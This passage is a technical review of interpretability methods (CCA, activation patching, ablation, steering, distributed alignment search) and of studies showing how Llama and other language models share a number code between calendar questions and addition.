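A rotation of this size can change the apparent meaning of a component. Suppose one component measures position in the list and the other measures distance from the middle, (i − 6.5)². If noise turns the position component by 17 degrees in one direction, its scores correlate at 0.99 with ln *i*, and the component looks like a compressed scale. If noise turns it the other way, the gaps between months' scores widen towards December. In either case, the two components still span the same plane of scores.

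The plane is therefore the safer thing to interpret. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) gives a model that makes this clear. Each table *k* consists of a common part, a private part and noise:

X_k = G S_k + C_k H_k + E_k.

The columns of *G* hold the common scores, and the columns of *C*_k hold the private ones. *S*_k and *H*_k map these scores to the columns of the table. For any invertible matrix *R*, G S_k equals (GR)(R⁻¹S_k), so without further assumptions about the columns of *G*, even perfect data could identify only the subspace they span.

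Textbooks don't always make this limit clear. *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) explains in what sense canonical directions are unique because its authors couldn't find a suitable account in earlier texts. The uncertainty can also differ between the two tables. *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) describes a case in which estimates of one table's directions approach the true ones as data accumulate, although no method can achieve this for the other table. This is a reason to test each reading on the month scores and the number scores separately.

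### Fitting the readings to the scores

A simple test measures how much of each predicted pattern lies in the plane of the components. Let *G* hold the scores on two components, uncorrelated and scaled to length 1, and let *t* be a predicted list of scores with its mean removed. The share of *t* that the components can reproduce is

R² = ‖Gᵀt‖² / ‖t‖².

Rotating the components doesn't change this value. Two random components would give 2/11, or about 0.18, on average. For a circular reading, the analyst averages the values for the cosine and the sine.

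In the plane of position and distance from the middle, order has an R² of 1, compressed size 0.98 and the yearly cycle 0.78. Because compressed size fits almost as well as order, an analyst should also check how well each reading predicts items left out of the fit, especially items at the ends. If the true scores are logarithmic and the analyst fits a straight line to eleven of them, the prediction is wrong by 0.27 standard deviations for July but 1.13 for January. Averaging the errors over all twelve items would partly hide this difference.

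Larger numbers provide a stronger test because they have no corresponding months. The analyst can keep the number directions fixed and score 21 to 32 using the same sentences as before. If the components encode the last digit, these numbers should repeat the scores of 1 to 12. If they encode a cycle of twelve, 25 should match 1. If a component encodes order on an even scale, the scores should keep rising in equal steps. If the scale is compressed, the scores should still rise, but the whole range from 21 to 32 should be smaller than the step from 1 to 2.

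A third domain, such as the letters A to L, can narrow the choice further. If the letters share the component, it probably encodes order or marks the first item. If they don't, a cycle or a digit code becomes more likely. Letters aren't a perfect control, since Gould and colleagues found signs that a model also represents their numerical positions in the alphabet. *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA* (2026) distinguishes the subspace that two data sets share from the one that all of them share. The comparison here should also be between subspaces, not individual components.

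Another check uses words outside all the lists. In sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2, the dictionary vectors for calendar years lie along a curve, and the angle around it follows the date. Vectors for people and ideas fall in roughly historical order when projected onto the same plane. For example, Saddam Hussein comes before Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, who come before Donald Trump. However, "medieval" and "fascism" land at about the same date, and the examples were chosen partly by hand. The equivalent test for months would use seasonal words. If a shared plane encodes the yearly cycle, "Christmas" should fall near December and "harvest" near the autumn months, although neither word has a number.

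## Whether the model uses the structure its domains share

A canonical correlation can be real and still make no difference to what a model does. CCA uses only the activations at a chosen layer, not the weights of later layers. If someone retrained those later layers to ignore a shared component, CCA would return the same correlations and directions. To find out whether a model uses a component, researchers have to change the component and see whether the model's answers change.

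### Ways to change an activation

Patching replaces part of an activation with the same part from another input. Let the columns of *U* be perpendicular directions of length 1. If *h* is the activation for the question the model is answering and *h′* is the activation for another question, the patched activation is

h + UUᵀ(h′ − h).

The patched activation has the same scores as *h′* along the directions in *U*, and its components orthogonal to them are unchanged. Suppose the model is answering "two months after April", and a researcher patches in part of its activation for "six months after October". If the answer changes from June to December, the patched part carried the starting month, because December is two months after October. If the answer changes to April, the patched part carried the final result.

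Patching between domains can show whether two domains share a plane or use separate ones, which CCA can't. If months and numbers share a plane, copying the activations in that plane from a month question into a sum should change the model's answer to the sum. If numbers instead use a perpendicular plane, the copy should have no effect, because the later layers read the sum from directions the patch didn't change.

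Ablation removes a component, either by subtracting UUᵀh or by setting the scores to their average over many inputs. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the model needs the component. A small drop is harder to interpret, because the model may have the same information elsewhere. Isolation keeps UUᵀh and discards the rest, to test whether the component is enough by itself.

Steering pushes an activation along a chosen direction or sets its scores to chosen values. This can produce activations that ordinary text never would, so if the output changes, the later layers respond to that direction but may not depend on it in normal use.

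All these methods require a subspace, and distributed alignment search (DAS) finds one by training. The researcher writes down a simple account of the task, such as "starting month plus number of months gives the answer", and chooses one of its variables. Training then adjusts the directions in *U*, with the model's weights frozen, until patching within the subspace changes the answers as the account predicts. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test pairs for which the patched model gives the predicted answer. Unlike CCA, which chooses directions by how well two tables correlate, DAS chooses them by their effect on the output.

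### How well Llama answers calendar questions

The most direct evidence on months and numbers comes from Feucht and colleagues, who applied these methods to Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model which month, weekday or hour comes a given amount of time after another, with amounts of up to two full cycles. They also asked it to add two numbers from 1 to 100.

| Task | Questions | Accuracy on all questions | When the sum stays within the first cycle | When it goes past |
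|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 288 | 65.3% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 98 | 71.4% | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 1,152 | 70.8% | 100% | 60.6% |
| Addition | 10,000 | 97.2% | – | – |

The model answered every month question correctly when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% when it fell in a later year. If the model worked out the answer by rotating around a circle of months, "four months after November" should be no harder than "four months after January". Large additions don't fully explain the gap, because accuracy past December was still only about 67% when the question added at most twelve months.

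However, this pattern depends on the prompt or the scoring. Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, made almost no errors on the month questions that Engels and colleagues used. They worded the questions differently and compared only the scores of month names. Llama-3.1-8B's errors are a reason to suspect that it represents the year as having a starting point, but the interventions are much better evidence.

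### The calculation at layer 18

Feucht and colleagues first patched whole activations to see where the information goes. The amount to be added reaches the last token of the question by layer 15. When they swapped the activation there between weekday questions, the model used the new amount with the original starting day 81% of the time. The starting day or month arrives a few layers later, and the answer is present at the last token after layer 18.

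They then trained DAS separately for each task. Just before the layer's MLP, the starting item and the amount could each be patched on their own. Just after it, accuracy for patching the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and the result could be patched instead.

| Task | Starting item, before the MLP | Amount added, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
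| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The subspaces had 8 dimensions for months and weekdays, and 14 to 16 for hours and addition. In plain sums, the model seems to have partly merged the two numbers before the MLP, since neither could be patched cleanly.

These scores are somewhat inflated. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly, and for weekdays there were only 70. They drew 4,096 pairs from these, so the 512 test pairs mostly recombined questions from training. This problem affects the overlap between tasks less, because each training run used only one task. Around layers 16 to 20, the result subspaces of different tasks overlapped far more than random subspaces did.

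### Patching between sums and calendar questions

If the model treats "six months after August" as 8 + 6, its activation at layer 18 should be interchangeable with the one for "6+8=". Feucht and colleagues tested this in both directions. For each pair of tasks, they combined the two result subspaces into one and patched within it.

When activations from "6+8=" were patched into a month question, the expected output was February, since 14 is two more than 12 and February is the second month. Across months, weekdays and hours, the model gave the predicted item at least 40% of the time. For months, it did so about as often as it correctly answers ordinary questions with the same sums. It didn't output 14, and the sum contains no information about months, so the later layers must have converted a number into a month name.

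In the other direction, patching from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made the model output 14 or 114. Counting answers with an extra hundred, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, and it never output a month. The researchers suggest that the extra hundred appears because calendar questions never need a hundreds digit, so the patched part doesn't specify one.

After patching, the model also output different numbers for sums that lead to the same month, such as 3 and 15, which both mean March. A code that held only the final month couldn't do this. Even when the model got a month question wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the patched output was the right sum (here 30) 63% of the time. Many of the model's mistakes therefore come from converting the sum into a month, not from the addition.

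These results are strong evidence that the domains share directions at the last token, because the layers that finish a sum could use a month activation without a fitted map between the two domains. The results don't show that the word "March" and the number 3 share directions when the model first processes them. The match is weaker for weekdays because of the model's unusual numbering, and a sizeable minority of the month patches failed.

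### Periods of 2, 5 and 10

Feucht and colleagues also asked what form the shared number takes. They trained linear probes on plain sums to recover

cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T),

where *n* is the sum and *T* is a period between 1 and 150. The probes worked best for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When the researchers applied the same probes to calendar questions without retraining them, the activations again formed circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, not 12 for months or 7 for weekdays.

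*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the interpretability company Goodfire's account of its own work, explains how the model can add using such circles. Each circle represents a number's remainder when divided by the circle's period. To add 8 and 6, the model can add 0 and 0 on the circle of period 2, 3 and 1 on the circle of period 5, and 8 and 6 on the circle of period 10. This gives remainders of 0, 4 and 4, which match those of 14.

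Periods of 2, 5 and 10 all repeat every ten numbers, so together they give only the last digit of a sum. The model needs something more to tell a sum of 4, which is April, from a sum of 14, which is February. The patched activations did seem to carry the tens digit, since the model output 14 or 114 rather than 4 or 24. But in the months task, only the probes with periods up to 10 overlapped clearly with the DAS subspace. The evidence that the model uses the shared structure is therefore good for the last digit but less complete for the tens digit.

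To test whether the circles affect the answer, the researchers steered them. For a target sum *n′*, they moved the activation's position on each circle to

α r (cos(2πn′/T), sin(2πn′/T)),

where *r* is its original distance from the centre. With α = 1, this would only turn the activation to a new angle. They used α = 10, which also pushed it ten times as far out. Averaged over all questions, the model then usually favoured the month, weekday or hour that matched the target. Individual questions were less reliable. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

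The steering shows that later layers respond to these directions as the addition account predicts, in tasks that weren't used to train the probes. But because the scaling factor was large, the steering doesn't show that the circles at their normal size determine the answer. Goodfire concedes that the story is "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The patching experiments give stronger evidence because they used values the model had produced itself.

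### The neurons that do the addition

An MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B computes two numbers from the activation, called the gate and the up value. It applies a fixed function to the gate, multiplies the result by the up value, and adds a fixed output vector, scaled by that product, to the residual stream. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons at layer 18 whose output vectors point largely into the DAS result subspace. With a cutoff chosen by eye, they found 28 for addition (about 0.2% of the layer's neurons), 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of the neurons found for months, weekdays and hours were among the 28 for addition.

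They then zeroed the 28 neurons, and in a separate test zeroed all the other MLP neurons at the layer instead. The table covers amounts of up to one cycle for the calendar tasks.

| Task | Normal accuracy | 28 neurons zeroed | Only the 28 kept | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |
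| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |

Zeroing the rest of the layer reduced accuracy only slightly, so the large drops come from zeroing these particular neurons rather than from disturbing the layer in general. But accuracy stayed well above chance with these neurons zeroed, so other parts of the model must also contribute. The effect was smaller for some other wordings. When the question was about a birthday some months away, accuracy was only 50.8% before zeroing the neurons and 34.1% after.

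The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. Some neurons show how multiplying the gate and up values helps with addition. For example, one neuron's gate is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its up value is active when the amount added leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. Their product is large only when both conditions hold, in which case the sum also leaves a remainder of 1. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, the gate responds to one of the two quantities being added and the up value to the other on calendar questions.

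Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Zeroing only these two on month questions moved some probability from the correct month to its neighbours. The calendar itself has no odd-even alternation, so this is good evidence that the model uses its number code for months.

The study doesn't explain how later layers turn 14 into February, and all its calendar questions count forwards.

### Earlier interventions on the circles

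Engels and colleagues had reached a seemingly different conclusion. They intervened in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B at the word for the starting day or month, not at the end of the question. They reduced the activations at that word to five PCA components and fitted a linear map from these to positions on a circle. To turn April into July, for example, they moved the activation to July's ideal position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all questions. They then measured how far the model's output shifted from the old answer to the new one.

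In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with that of the other day or month, especially for weekdays. It also usually worked better than replacing all five PCA components and leaving the rest unchanged, probably because the unchanged part still contained traces of the original day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day or month to the last token.

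They also tried positions that no weekday occupies, varying the angle and the distance from the centre. In Mistral 7B, the answer depended mainly on the angle. In a further test, they fitted the circle within the weekday plane that their sparse autoencoder had found at layer 8. Interventions in this plane were slightly weaker than those using the five PCA components, but they carried over much better to nearby layers. This makes it less likely that the circle's effect came only from fitting a map to the task.

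The researchers' experiments show that a position on the circle is enough for the model to identify which day or month the question starts from. They don't establish the researchers' broader conclusion that circles are the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks, because a model could pass this test either by rotating around the circle or by reading "August" off the circle, converting it to 8 and adding.

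Feucht and colleagues intervened later in the calculation, at layer 18, where the two possibilities differ and no clear circle for the answer has appeared yet. The best reading of both studies is that Llama-3.1-8B uses the calendar circle to identify the starting month and a number code to do the addition. Mistral 7B could work differently, and nobody appears to have run the same cross-task patches on it.

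### Interventions on components shared across layers

Neither study used CCA to choose what to change. Xu and colleagues did, by intervening on the subspaces that generalized CCA found across the middle and late layers of Llama-3.1 70B. The model's main task was to name a word from its description after seeing up to 48 examples, so the results don't concern calendar units or numbers.

They first corrupted the prompt, for example by replacing the description that the model had to identify. Then they restored only the part of the activation in the shared subspace and measured the share of the lost performance that came back:

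(log p_patched − log p_corrupted) / (log p_clean − log p_corrupted),

where *p* is the probability of the right word. With 24 examples in the prompt, patching around layer 42 recovered 98% of the loss from a corrupted final description. If the example descriptions or the example words were corrupted instead, the best recovery was 91% and 88%, at around layer 40. Random subspaces of the same size recovered much less.

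Ablating the shared subspace did the most damage around layers 44 to 45 and 77 to 78. There, the log-probability of the right word fell by more than 1, so its probability typically fell to less than 37% of what it had been. The model could still often find the word, so it must have other ways to find it. Even so, keeping only the shared subspace left performance close to normal except in the final layers.

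The random baseline is rather easy to beat. Xu and colleagues kept the principal components that hold 95% of the variance before running generalized CCA. Random directions hold much less of the variance, so replacing them changes the activation less. The comparison shows that the shared subspace matters more than an arbitrary one, but not that it matters because it is shared across layers. A better comparison would use the same number of directions, with similar variance but a poor match between layers.

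The researchers' most relevant test for months and numbers moved structure from one context to another. They learned a rotation between the model's subspaces under two different sets of examples. They then measured the difference between two concepts in one context, rotated it, and added it to an activation in the other context. This should change the model's answer from one concept to the other, and they tested it on concepts they had not used to learn the rotation.

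At layer 44, the log-probability of the new word relative to the old one rose by about 17, which multiplies the odds in favor of the new word by more than 20 million. This effect was close to that of a difference taken from the same context and far larger than that of random subspaces.

The result is good causal evidence for a shared arrangement across contexts. A similar test could rotate the difference between the activations for 3 and 5 and add it to the activation for March, to see whether the model treats the sum as May. Success would show that the two arrangements match and that later layers use the month's position, but not that the model itself connects months with numbers, because the researcher supplies the rotation.

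### Steering along components shared by two kinds of proof

Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, applied PCA and then CCA to paired proofs. Each pair gave the same argument once in ordinary English and once in logical symbols. For most of their tests, they averaged the activations over each proof, kept the components that explained 98% of the variance, and took 32 canonical directions from the English side. They then steered the model along these directions while it reasoned in English. With *P* as the projection onto the subspace, the steered activation is

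h + λ‖h‖ · Ph/‖Ph‖.

The formula amplifies the activation's existing component in the subspace, and λ sets by how much. For each model and benchmark, the researchers chose λ and the layer using separate development questions.

Steering improved accuracy over ordinary step-by-step answers in all 20 combinations of five models and four logic benchmarks, by 1.6 to 11 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B on FOLIO, a set of logical inference problems, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 61.1%. The gains were not unusually large, since in 13 of the 20 combinations the unsteered model did better than the steered one when it saw three worked examples first or took a majority vote over three attempts.

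Fang and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B along random directions on PrOntoQA, a benchmark of artificial multi-step proofs. Random steering brought no consistent gain and often lowered accuracy. Steering in the opposite direction along the shared subspace lowered accuracy sharply. Steering along the PrOntoQA subspace also improved results on another logic benchmark by 2.6 to 4.4 points, but it left accuracy on a commonsense test almost unchanged, at 65.0% compared with 65.2%.

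These controls make it unlikely that just any change of similar size would have helped. It is less clear that the subspace encodes logic. The words with the largest share of their activation in the subspace were names and concepts, which the two versions of a proof naturally share. Steering also shortened the model's incorrect answers by almost ten steps on average. Answers that ran past a length limit counted as wrong, so some of the gain could come from the model finishing more answers within the limit.

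For months and numbers, this experiment is less informative than patching, because strengthening a whole subspace can improve or damage performance without showing what any particular position in it means. If a canonical component places March and 3 together, it is more useful to test whether changing its score from 3 to 5 changes the answer accordingly.

### A probe that reads dates the model doesn't use

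A component can also predict the right values almost perfectly yet have no measurable effect. In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) studied questions such as how many days are between 15 March and 22 June. They trained a linear probe to read the day of the year, as a sine and a cosine, from the activations of Gemma 2 2B. At the best layer, the probe reached an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

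They then ablated the probe's directions at layer 1, where R² was 0.981. Accuracy on the duration questions fell by only 0.6 percentage points, about as much as when they ablated random directions. Removing a four-dimensional subspace that they had trained for its effect on the answers reduced accuracy from 42% to 0%. Across four models, removing such subspaces reduced accuracy by 42 to 51 points, compared with at most 0.3 for random ones.

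This applies closely to CCA. Without regularization, a linear probe for the sine and cosine of the date spans the same directions as CCA between the activations and a table of those two values. Both methods use only the covariances of the activations with the target. Fadnavis and colleagues make the difference precise. A probe's best direction is proportional to

Σ⁻¹c,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and *c* is their covariance with the date. The directions that affect the output most depend on how the output changes with the activation, which is a property of the later layers. There is no general reason for the two to coincide.

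For example, the same kind of probe reached an R² of 0.956 on dates in an untrained Pythia 1.4B. The dates contain different words and digits, so even random weights give them different activations, and a linear probe can find their order. High accuracy on dates is therefore not evidence that the model has learned to use them.

But the ablation could have failed for other reasons. The direction a probe uses to read the date can differ from the direction in which activations move as the date changes, just as *w* can differ from *Aw* in CCA. If the two are 80 degrees apart, removing the probe's direction leaves 98% of the length of the movement, which later layers could still use. The model may also store the date in several ways. So the result shows that this model doesn't need these particular directions at layer 1, but it may still use the date.

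The contrasting subspace also needs to be interpreted with caution. Fadnavis and colleagues call their method DAS, but they trained the subspace by removing it, not by swapping values between prompts. They also write that training minimized the model's error with the subspace removed. Taken literally, that would find directions whose removal does little harm, so they presumably maximized the error instead. A subspace chosen this way may not contain dates, because removing anything the model needs to produce a sensible answer would also increase the error. Performance on unrelated prompts fell far less, by about 3 points on average, so the subspace seems fairly specific to duration questions. Swapping in values from another question would have been a better test of its content.

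The probe's plane and a trained subspace of the same dimension were about 88 degrees apart, as expected for random planes. The two could still be related, because related subspaces can be nearly perpendicular in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Even the subspace of directions that most affect the output under small changes, which was computed directly, was 85.3 degrees from the trained one, only 2.3 degrees closer than chance. The ablation results are therefore more informative than the angle.

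Feucht and colleagues trained probes for sums in Llama-3.1-8B in a similar way, with better results. The probe directions overlapped substantially with the DAS subspaces, and steering along them changed the model's answers. One difference is that these probes were trained at the token and layer where the model was doing the calculation. Correlation alone can't show whether a component is important or irrelevant.

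### An intervention on components shared by months and numbers

The Llama questions suggest a way to combine CCA with patching. An analyst could pair "six months after August" with "6+8=", instead of March with 3, and take both activations at the last token after layer 18. Experiments support this pairing. Month questions with amounts up to 24 give sums from 2 to 36, so averaging all questions with the same sum would give 35 paired rows, one per sum, instead of twelve.

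CCA on some of these sums would give a few month directions and their matching number directions. The analyst could then patch from a month question into a sum left out of the fit. Copying the activation's components along the number directions, unchanged, would test whether the two domains share directions. If that failed, the analyst could use the CCA fit to convert the month scores into number scores and patch those in instead. If only the converted scores worked, that would suggest that months and numbers share an arrangement but use separate directions for it.

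The comparison should include directions with similar variance but low canonical correlation, since random directions are too easy to beat. It should also include CCA fitted to shuffled pairs. Scores should stay within the range the model normally produces. The analyst should try moving activations along both *w* and *Aw*.

We already have reason to expect the unchanged copy to work at layer 18 in Llama-3.1-8B. The result is harder to predict at the word "March" itself, where the model has a calendar circle and may not yet have turned the month into a number.
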